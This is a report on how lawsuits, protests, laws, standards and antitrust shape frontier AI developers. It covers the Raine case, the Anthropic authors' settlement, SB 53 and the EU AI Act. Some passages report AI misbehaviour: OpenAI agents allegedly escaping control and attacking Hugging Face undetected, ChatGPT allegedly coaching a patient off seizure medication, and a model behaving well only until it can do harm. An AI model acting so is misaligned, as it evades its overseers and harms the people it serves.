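OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argues that ChatGPT told him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown signs of risk for years before he used it. OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of the product.

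OpenAI changed ChatGPT anyway. On the day the Raines sued, it acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. By the end of September, it had introduced parental controls, which can alert parents if the system detects a teenager in acute distress, and had begun sending sensitive conversations to models that reason longer before answering. It later began estimating users' ages. The Raines had asked the court for age checks and parental controls, and OpenAI introduced versions of both before any judge had considered the request.

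The suit probably sped up these changes, but OpenAI also faced other pressure. That September the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from OpenAI and other companies about chatbots and children, and Matthew Raine testified before the Senate. His family's case was part of the reason officials were paying attention, so the suit's effect is hard to separate from that of government pressure.

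The suit had less to do with the retirement of GPT-4o, the model Adam had used. OpenAI first tried to retire it in early August 2025, before the Raines sued, but brought it back when users complained. It removed the model from the consumer app on 13 February 2026.

The lawsuits continued after the changes. Charbel Habib and Soha Samaha, a Lebanese couple, sued OpenAI after their 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026. They allege that he had asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before his death and that nobody alerted them, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). No court has tested their account. If it is right, the new safeguards missed a case very like the one that prompted them. OpenAI's parental alerts work only if parent and child have linked their accounts, which many families won't have done. Mathias's parents want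 children's access to ChatGPT restricted until its safety has been independently verified, which would cost OpenAI far more than an optional setting.

### Slow courts and fast releases

In January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated the Raine case with about a dozen others and put them all on hold until the court assigned a trial judge, as MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports. By December there were 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

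More than 15 months after the Raines sued OpenAI, the families still did not know whether the law could hold the company responsible. In that time OpenAI had gone from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. A verdict about GPT-4o will concern a product that consumers can no longer use, but it could still matter a good deal because it would show every developer what counts as a defective chatbot.

Damages alone may not worry OpenAI much. If it lost all 33 cases and paid $20 million in each, the total would be $660 million, or about 3% of its annualised revenue at the end of 2025. The publicity and the prospect of many more cases are probably worse for it.

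### The authors' settlement with Anthropic

The largest payment so far came from a lawsuit that three authors filed against Anthropic in August 2024 for copying their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training models on books Anthropic had bought was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that the company had no right to build a library from more than seven million pirated copies. He then let the three authors sue on behalf of other authors and publishers whose books Anthropic had downloaded.

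Copyright owners can win damages without proving how much money they lost. American law generally lets a court award between $750 and $150,000 for each work, with the highest awards reserved for deliberate infringement. The case covered about 482,000 works, so Anthropic faced damages of between about $360 million and $72 billion. The company was valued at $183 billion at the time, but it had far less than $72 billion available to pay damages.

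In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to settle authors' claims over its past copying by paying $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 per work before legal fees, and destroying the pirated files. The payment schedule runs until September 2027. The settlement doesn't cover claims over anything Anthropic's models produce, and it gives the company no licence for future training.

Anthropic's settlement with book authors mostly changed its costs. The company kept its models, and it had started buying and scanning printed books before the authors sued. Other developers may have changed more, since they now know roughly how much they could have to pay for each book they pirate.

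A later case against OpenAI suggests that developers take copyright seriously. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, say that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from the medication that controlled her seizures. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports their lawyers' main argument, that the company knew how to build a hard limit. As proof, they cite OpenAI's rulebook for its models, which makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule that users can't override but gives less weight to its guidance against regulated medical advice. Fear of copyright suits may explain the difference, although copied text is also much easier to define than bad medical advice.

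Safety campaigners can't easily repeat what the authors did, because the authors had nearly half a million similar claims, each with a minimum amount of damages. Someone who thinks a developer is training a dangerous model hasn't been injured yet and has no fixed amount to multiply across many claims.

### Protests, blockades and hunger strikes

People who can't sue can still protest. Protesters regularly gathered at the Musk trial with signs against both Musk and Altman, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Three groups organise many of the protests at the companies' offices. PauseAI wants to pause development of the most powerful AI and doesn't let members break the law. Stop AI wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and has blocked entrances. Stop the AI Race wants chief executives to promise to pause if everyone else does.

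| When | Where | Action | Demand | Size | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 and February 2025 | OpenAI, San Francisco | Stop AI blocked entrances | Stop building human-level AI for good | A handful of people | Arrests; no known concession |
| June 2025 | Google DeepMind, London | PauseAI rally | Keep a promise to be open about safety testing | About 60 | No known concession |
| September 2025 | Anthropic, San Francisco, and Google DeepMind, London | Hunger strikes | Stop the race, or promise to stop if others do | A few people | No promise at the time |
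| March 2026 | Anthropic, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race rally | Promise to pause if everyone else does | A few dozen to a couple of hundred | No promise at the time |

Michaël Trazzi, who organised the March 2026 rally, went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind for a week in September 2025. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, he said that a one-day protest puts no real pressure on a company, and that creating pressure takes "coming every day" and "actually being annoying".

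He could point to some later progress. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told an interviewer that he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country agreed. That September, he endorsed Amodei's call for slower development. But by then, hundreds of employees at the leading companies had asked for something similar, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Both are much more likely causes than a few hunger strikers. Hassabis's statement about a pause also committed him to little, as did Altman's later offer to slow down alongside rivals.

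Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American branch, has said the protests are small because people who really understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". Protests could draw on plenty of public anger. In an NBC News poll cited by Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, American voters had a worse net opinion of AI than of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First thinks that jobs, surveillance, children and data centres would bring out far bigger crowds than extinction. The writer Anton Leicht objects that a movement covering every concern will drop the most extreme risks, which already come last among the public's worries about AI. Parents who protest might well win better parental controls, but they may not care how OpenAI trains its next model.

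### What can campaigners learn from cage-free eggs?

Animal welfare groups have a much better record against companies, and some people want to copy their methods. In a typical campaign, a group privately asks a restaurant chain to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a certain date. If the chain refuses, the group protests at its restaurants, runs advertisements against it and embarrasses its executives. When the chain agrees, the group stops, thanks it publicly and moves on to a competitor.

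Companies have made more than 2,000 such pledges. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition that runs these campaigns, says companies have kept about nine in ten of those that have come due. The coalition has an interest in reporting a high figure, but the share of American laying hens kept outside cages did rise from around a tenth in the mid-2010s to about 40% by 2024, helped by several state laws. In 2019 Saulius Šimčikas of the research group Rethink Priorities estimated that the campaigns affected between 9 and 120 years of chicken life per dollar spent.

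A former campaigner objects that such campaigns work only where they can cost a company more than giving in would. This is the inequality from the first section, and egg campaigns satisfy it easily. Suppose a chain buys 100 million eggs a year and cage-free eggs cost five cents more each, so giving in costs $5 million a year. If the chain thinks a campaign has a 50% chance of costing it $20 million in profit, the expected cost of refusing is $10 million, so it should give in.

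Delaying a frontier model costs a developer far more than switching to higher-welfare eggs costs a food company. Even by its organisers' own count, the 2026 boycott of ChatGPT would have cost OpenAI at most $360 million. A delay of several months could easily cost more than that, and the company might also lose its lead. No campaign so far has threatened a loss close to that size.

The condition does hold for demands that are easier to meet. A developer gives up very little by publishing a safety report on time, saying who is allowed to halt a training run, or adding a setting for parents. Even a small campaign might win these changes, especially if it embarrasses the company in front of its staff, as the campaign against Brockman's super PAC did.

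Groups with more limited aims than Stop AI are in a better position to bargain, because a company can end their protests by meeting their demands. A restaurant chain that agrees to buy cage-free eggs, for example, no longer faces protests on that subject, but OpenAI would still face protests from Stop AI after granting it a small request.

### Does a radical wing help the moderates?

Stop AI's blockades might still help more moderate groups by making them look more reasonable. Several researchers have tested whether the confrontational part of a movement, which they call its radical flank, has this effect.

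Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants in 2022. Participants read about an animal rights or climate movement that had a moderate group and a second group, which was described as more radical to some participants than to others. They supported the moderates more when the second group used radical tactics, but radical aims alone didn't have this effect. The design isolates the cause well, but participants only read a short description, which is very different from being stuck behind a roadblock.

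In a 2024 paper, Markus Ostarek and colleagues studied a real protest instead. They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's ring road, in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and tended to rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. However, the rise was small, and without a comparison group that had missed the protest, the researchers couldn't rule out the influence of a United Nations climate summit taking place at the same time.

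Social Change Lab, the research group behind that survey, credits the protest group Insulate Britain with getting home insulation onto the political agenda. The public disliked its roadblocks, and Insulate Britain said it had failed, but more moderate groups later won policy changes.

There is also good evidence of backlash. In six experiments published in 2020, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that people, even those who had sympathised with the cause, supported a movement less after reading that its members had blocked a road or damaged property. The political scientist Omar Wasow used rainfall to separate the effect of violent protests in the American civil rights era from other causes, since fewer people riot in the rain. He estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans.

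These results are compatible. Radical tactics seem to hurt the groups that use them and sometimes help a separate, milder group. That benefit depends on the public telling the two apart, which could be hard when they have names like PauseAI, Stop AI and Stop the AI Race. The studies also measure public opinion, and a two-point rise in support for a moderate group is unlikely to change a developer's mind by itself.

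### Threats and violence

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat by an activist, reportedly a senior member of Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI publicly condemned violence.

On 10 April 2026, between 3 and 4 a.m., someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. He reportedly had a manifesto listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives, and he had written about the risk that AI would destroy humanity. Within 48 hours, police arrested two more people, reportedly unconnected to him, for shooting at the house, then released them pending investigation.

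The man had also posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Many people outside the AI world were less troubled, and some social media users asked how to contribute to his bail.

The attack didn't lead to any known change in OpenAI's plans, but it gave companies a reason to treat critics as a security problem and their staff a reason to avoid protesters outside their offices. This could hurt groups like PauseAI in particular, because frightened engineers are unlikely to stop and talk to them.

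Safety groups had already begun to distance themselves from violent language. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety parted with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down.

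Activists disagree about what would prevent another attack. Leicht worries that a popular movement would tie reasonable organisations to extremists they can't control. Transformer argues that organised politics gives angry people an alternative to violence, and notes that decades of climate warnings have led to little violence against oil executives. The comparison is encouraging, but few climate activists believed one company might kill everyone within a few years.

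## When does it work better to go through governments and standards?

Going through a government works better when a demand, such as pausing a dangerous training run, would be a large sacrifice for a developer and do little good unless its rivals complied too. A law can bind every developer that sells in a country, and it still applies after a company replaces its chief executive. But a law usually takes years to pass, is weakened somewhat in the process, and depends on who wins elections. By December 2026, American and European laws required frontier developers to publish and report a good deal of information, but none limited how fast they could build.

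### What a law adds, and what it costs

A law adds a penalty for refusing, and it can also reduce the competitive disadvantage of complying. Suppose a safety test delays each new model by two months. A company that runs the test alone falls two months behind its competitors, but if all five leading developers have to run it, the delay doesn't change their relative positions.

Seeking a law can work better even when it is less likely to succeed, because a law can bind more developers for longer. Suppose a campaigner has a 50% chance of persuading one developer to adopt the test, and the developer would keep its promise for two years. On average, she can expect one company-year of testing. With a 10% chance of getting a law that binds five developers for ten years, she can expect five company-years. But the law might take three years to pass and come into force, so approaching the company is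 still the better choice if she expects the danger next summer.

Government rules can take more than three years to arrive. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models in August 2026. California moved faster. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that tech industry lobbying weakened SB 53, and that the final law traded away safety and liability provisions.

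Laws also go out of date. Many apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. Ball points out that legislators chose these thresholds before developers learned to get much better reasoning from extra training at the end, so some frontier models fell below them. He would regulate companies instead of individual models, which would also cover models the companies use only internally.

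### Promises a company can take back

In its September 2023 safety framework, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. If Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer commits to pausing.

Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others continued with weaker safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. This is a reasonable argument, but Anthropic already had fierce rivals when it promised to pause. A promise to pause matters most when competition is intense, which is also when a company has the most reason to withdraw it. Anthropic needed its own board's approval for the change, but did not need approval from anyone outside the company.

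SB 53 was already in force and doesn't prevent this kind of change. The law requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but they can rewrite them at any time if they publish the new version and their reasons for the change within 30 days. It mainly stops a company from quietly ignoring its current framework.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is no harder to abandon. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four commitments. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor or evaluator check it too, and have an independent committee of directors oversee all this.

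These commitments have no legal force. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. The auditor's job is to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so a company could pass with weak controls that work as designed. None of the four commitments defines when a company must hold back a model.

The accord could still become the basis for a law, since its text says it "may make sense to codify these steps". Rosenbacke and colleagues looked at fifty older ways of checking power, from football referees to bank supervision, and found that almost every one began as a rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. Bank supervision started as an agreement among banks before statutes made it binding. But the study only covered mechanisms that caught on, so it can't show how many voluntary rules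 failed.

### What the binding rules require

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier developers' transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The EU's rules go further in some respects.

| Law | When it applies | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Makes large developers publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state |
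| California's 2026 laws on auditors | Passed in 2026 | Deal with who may act as an independent auditor of AI |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Imposes duties much like SB 53's, with 72 hours to report an incident |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Adds a yearly independent audit |
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | Makes developers of the most capable models assess and reduce severe risks; lets the EU's AI Office demand information, test models and restrict their sale |

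SB 53's heaviest duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and take in over $500 million a year, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Anthropic endorsed the law in September 2025, saying it would prefer a federal law but that the technology would keep advancing whether or not Washington agreed on one.

The penalties vary a lot. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. At the end of 2025 OpenAI's annualised revenue was more than $20 billion, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which would have been about $600 million for OpenAI.

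*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, treats SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence. Companies design and disclose their own safeguards, and the state checks their claims, which gives officials a better basis for stricter rules later. This approach makes sense if there will be time for later rules. It also depends on how California implements the law, including how detailed it expects frameworks to be and how it sorts through incident reports.

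### California's case against OpenAI

The most important enforcement so far relies on laws much older than SB 53. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026, subpoenaed OpenAI in late September and sued it on 16 November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and a nineteenth-century public nuisance law. SB 53 might have been hard to apply, because most of the incidents it makes developers report involve death or injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt in the attack.

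The complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off its experimental models, and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. It also alleges that OpenAI did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the allegedly risky practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major developer has found.

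Bonta also calls OpenAI's public assurances about safety deceptive. If he wins on this point, other voluntary promises may gain some legal force. A developer could still decline to promise anything, but one that publicly promised outside audits and didn't have them done would risk a lawsuit.

Unlike most private plaintiffs, the state can sue without having been injured itself, but the case may take a long time. Local governments in California sued paint manufacturers in 2000, arguing that lead paint in homes was a public nuisance, and settled for $305 million in 2019.

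California also took a financial risk by suing. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. This dependence gives California a reason to go easy on the two companies, so the lawsuit is fairly good evidence that the state is still willing to confront one of them.

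### Washington and the states

State AI laws are vulnerable to federal opposition. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them, and cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which federal rules could override laws like Colorado's AI Act. xAI and the Justice Department sued over that act, and Colorado replaced it with a weaker, notice-based law before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes these moves and the privacy group EPIC's argument that neither a president nor an agency can cancel state laws.

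A president can easily undo executive action in the other direction too. Joe Biden's October 2023 order made developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

Only Congress can clearly settle which rules apply nationally. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). They introduced their FRONTIER Act in July. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

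Then the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Trahan is rewriting the bill so that it would override only state laws weaker than its own rules. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would also require disclosure and audits when developers use AI to build better AI. Obernolte hadn't agreed to these changes by 1 December.

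The same bill went from overriding strict state laws to protecting them within about five months, but it may still not pass. The Democrats will have 56 senators, four short of the 60 they usually need to force a vote. They will also have about 259 of the 435 House members, well short of the two-thirds they would need to override a veto by Trump. So a federal law before 2029 will probably need some Republican support.

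Stronger proposals are less likely to pass. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced bills to pause systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process is working, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violations. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that both bills are still in committee.

### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

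A standard is a written agreement on how to do something, such as testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Standards are voluntary at first, but a large buyer can make its suppliers follow one by writing it into their contracts. The Pentagon, for example, makes contractors that handle sensitive information follow cybersecurity requirements written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency. Buyers can also use contracts to remove safeguards, as the Pentagon tried to do with Anthropic.

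Courts can also give a standard force. If someone sues a developer for negligence, the court asks what a reasonably careful developer would have done, and a widely used standard is good evidence of this. But companies can't always protect themselves by agreeing to do very little. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Most tugs at the time didn't have radios, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may have been too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

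A law can also refer to a standard, as the EU does with its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. SB 53 is looser, requiring large developers to explain how their frameworks take account of national standards, international standards and industry best practices.

So whoever writes the best practices may be writing part of the law. One likely author is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its member companies know more about frontier models than anyone else, and they fund the Forum. Suppose they have to agree on how many of 100 dangerous requests a safe model may answer, and their current models answer between two and six. Each company has a reason to reject any limit below its own model's number, so they will find it easiest to agree on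 a limit of six.

They could also set a standard too demanding for newcomers. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when a competitor's model can clear it. In either case, it would help if the drafting committee included people who aren't paid by the members.

### How much do companies influence the rules?

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. They count industry influence as regulatory capture only if the resulting policy harms the public interest, so lobbying for a good law doesn't count. Fifteen of the experts described agenda-setting, in which companies steer officials towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence through academics, and nine mentioned companies' control over information that officials need.

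These figures count how many experts raised each method, not how well it worked. The experts came from academia, government and civil society, so nobody from industry could challenge their views. Control over information is still a plausible worry, since regulators usually have to ask the developer what an unreleased model can do.

For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture and marked each place where one appeared in 100 news articles. The articles covered the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. The researchers found 249 instances. The most common kinds were trying to shape public debate (often by claiming that regulation stifles innovation) and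 breaking or stretching existing laws.

The count covers what journalists reported about four events that companies were trying hard to influence. Birhane and colleagues say they didn't try to measure how much capture occurs. Some of what they counted, such as alleged copyright violations, may have had no effect on a regulator. Both studies are more useful as checklists of what to look for than as estimates of how often companies succeed.

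Industry sometimes loses fights over AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In 2026 a trade group for tech companies asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts both defeats. The trade group estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but the figure depends on its own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

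A less visible kind of influence comes from the small number of people who understand the subject. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the expert group that first proposed California's "trust but verify" approach. He also worked on the Carnegie report about carrying it out, and is now a trustee at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie report, now works at OpenAI. The report discloses both moves, and neither shows that its advice was biased. But officials who want experts with no ties to any developer will have trouble finding enough.

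### Why developers can't simply agree to slow down

The heads of several leading developers said in September that the industry should slow down, but they may break the law if they agree with each other on how to do it. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. For example, if two rivals agreed to each release a model every eight months instead of every four, their customers would get half as many improvements for the same subscription.

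On 18 September, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action against the companies that make these products. As The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’* explains, they accept that any company can slow down by itself and object only to rivals agreeing to slow down together. They will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, not just friendly public statements. The new models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released by mid-November won't help their case.

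But developers can't ignore the threat, because private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. If a slowdown made ChatGPT worth $2 a month less to 50 million subscribers for a year, they would lose $1.2 billion, and OpenAI could owe $3.6 billion.

An agreement between competitors may violate antitrust law even if they say it was for safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, which the association had defended as a way to prevent dangerous buildings. The court held that the association could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. There are good reasons to be suspicious of such claims. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay devices that reduced pollution, and the companies settled without admitting it.

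Competition officials see less of a problem. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, has offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, says legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points to a 2014 government statement that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyberattacks. That statement is a good model for sharing jailbreaks or warning signs of sabotage, but it doesn't settle whether competitors can agree on how fast to develop models or when to release them.

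*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from competition. The French developer Mistral has made a similar complaint. Ferguson and Mistral have a point, because the companies would decide in private how much to compete.

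Only a government can remove the legal risk of an agreement among developers. The Justice Department can review a proposed agreement and say that it doesn't plan to sue, but private plaintiffs still could. An existing law offers partial protection by reducing damages for some registered joint research. Congress could pass a narrow exemption, or it could limit the pace of development directly, for example by forbidding anyone to train a model above a certain size until it has passed a particular test. Developers that obeyed such a rule wouldn't need an agreement, and the public could see what the limit was. American law also generally lets competitors lobby together for a rule that they couldn't lawfully agree on among themselves.

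An American law still couldn't bind a developer in China that trains its models there and sells them elsewhere. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Dario Amodei considers the more ambitious forms of global agreement unlikely. They respond that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites. Inspectors can count missiles, but to check a limit on training they would probably need to see what a data centre's chips were doing, which both governments and companies would be reluctant to show them.

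## Does helping a careful developer speed up dangerous AI?

Helping a careful developer probably brings dangerous AI at least slightly closer. This can still reduce overall risk if the help makes that developer safer and the developer stays near the frontier. Anyone who works for a developer, invests in it or gives it safety tools faces this trade-off, because each of these makes the company stronger. It is very hard to tell which effect is larger, and even people who have argued about it for years rely mostly on guesses.

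### Five ways that help can speed things up

An engineer who makes a developer's models more capable speeds up AI progress directly. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from a career-advice nonprofit, argues that training larger models on more data speeds up progress most, and that fine-tuning and building applications contribute less. Since the guide's last substantial revision in August 2024, developers have greatly improved their models' reasoning with extra training after pretraining, so an engineer who works on that stage may now speed up progress about as much as one who works on pretraining.

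Safety work can speed up AI development by making models easier to sell. A business will hand more work to an agent that reliably follows instructions, and its payments help fund the next model.

Investors and donors pay for computing power, so their money lets a developer train a larger model sooner. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, says critics are wrong to think AI would have arrived much more slowly without his money. But he accepts that their criticism is fair if investors should choose as though they were deciding for everyone who reasons as they do. Although a developer can easily replace one such investor, it may struggle to replace all of them.

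A new developer can make its competitors hurry. In the forum discussion *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one commenter feared that OpenAI and Anthropic, both supposedly safety-minded, were speeding up progress by racing each other. The post *Anthropic AI made the right call* defends the release of Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model that beat OpenAI's GPT-4 in some ways. It argues that investors expect large profits from a company whose product is clearly the best and fund it heavily, but split their money and expect less profit when several companies have similar products. This reasoning is sensible, but Anthropic's enormous computing commitments suggest that competition hasn't left developers short of money so far.

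A reputation for care also attracts staff and money that a reckless company couldn't get. Jacob Coxon, for example, joined Anthropic because of its reputation and then worked on pretraining. His move may not have sped up the industry much, since he had been doing similar work at OpenAI, but someone who came from a university would have added to the industry's workforce. There are also too few outside critics. A commenter on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* worries that academia has lost much of its potential to judge developers and advise governments independently.

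### The case for helping

A careful developer at the frontier can set norms for the others. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's 2023 safety framework influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which published their own within about a year. The British government had also asked leading developers for safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so Anthropic wasn't the only cause. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it hopes other developers will learn from. But a leader can also weaken norms. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which gave every competitor an excuse to do the same.

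Such a developer can also do safety research on the most capable models, which may have problems that weaker models don't. It can share the results if it chooses.

A careful developer can also speak to governments with some authority. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks Congress to make frontier developers publish test results, safety frameworks and regular risk reports. It also opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's proposal. Legislators may take this more seriously from a company that would have to obey the rules than from a nonprofit, though they also have to consider whether the rules would suit Anthropic.

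In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why he took a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. He thinks the technology Anthropic is building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be allowed to impose such a risk. But he believes Anthropic is unusually likely to do useful things, such as sharing evidence of danger and supporting good regulation. He thinks these probably outweigh its contribution to the race, and he feels worse when he imagines the industry without Anthropic.

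One reader replied that the post reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic. That is a little unfair, because Carlsmith explains that some competitors would continue whatever Anthropic did, so closing Anthropic wouldn't stop the race. Carlsmith partly makes a better objection himself. He is wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing at a crippling cost to its business, and halting a dangerous model for a long time could have that cost.

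### The case against

Coxon argues that no company can responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks unless governments step in or the industry slows down together. Common Dreams quotes him describing entry into the race's final stage as "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company’s Slack". He also asked researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway". In his view, a company's good intentions don't help much, because the race pushes it to take the same risks as its rivals.

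Another argument is that some safety problems take a long time to solve. One respondent to 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, a survey of experts, imagines a problem that would take 20 years to solve before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people, or 10 years with an AGI to study. If humanity has only five years between the first AGI and disaster, researchers could solve half the problem in those five years. The other half would take ten years of work before AGI, and every month of acceleration leaves less time for that earlier work.

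The same respondent thinks careful companies can't protect everyone, because whichever team is most mistakenly optimistic will release its system first. Another respondent called it "extremely irresponsible" to speed up progress so that friendlier companies win.

### Training models on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is probably the best-known safety work that also made AI more useful. A model writes several answers to a request, and people say which they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then train the first model to write answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until early 2021, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT.

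Christiano wanted to solve the easier part of alignment first. RLHF works when people can judge whether an answer is good, but it can fail when a bad answer looks good or when a model behaves well only until it has a chance to do serious harm. He thought researchers would learn more about these failures by building the system than by arguing about it, and the more ambitious methods he wanted to try needed the same techniques.

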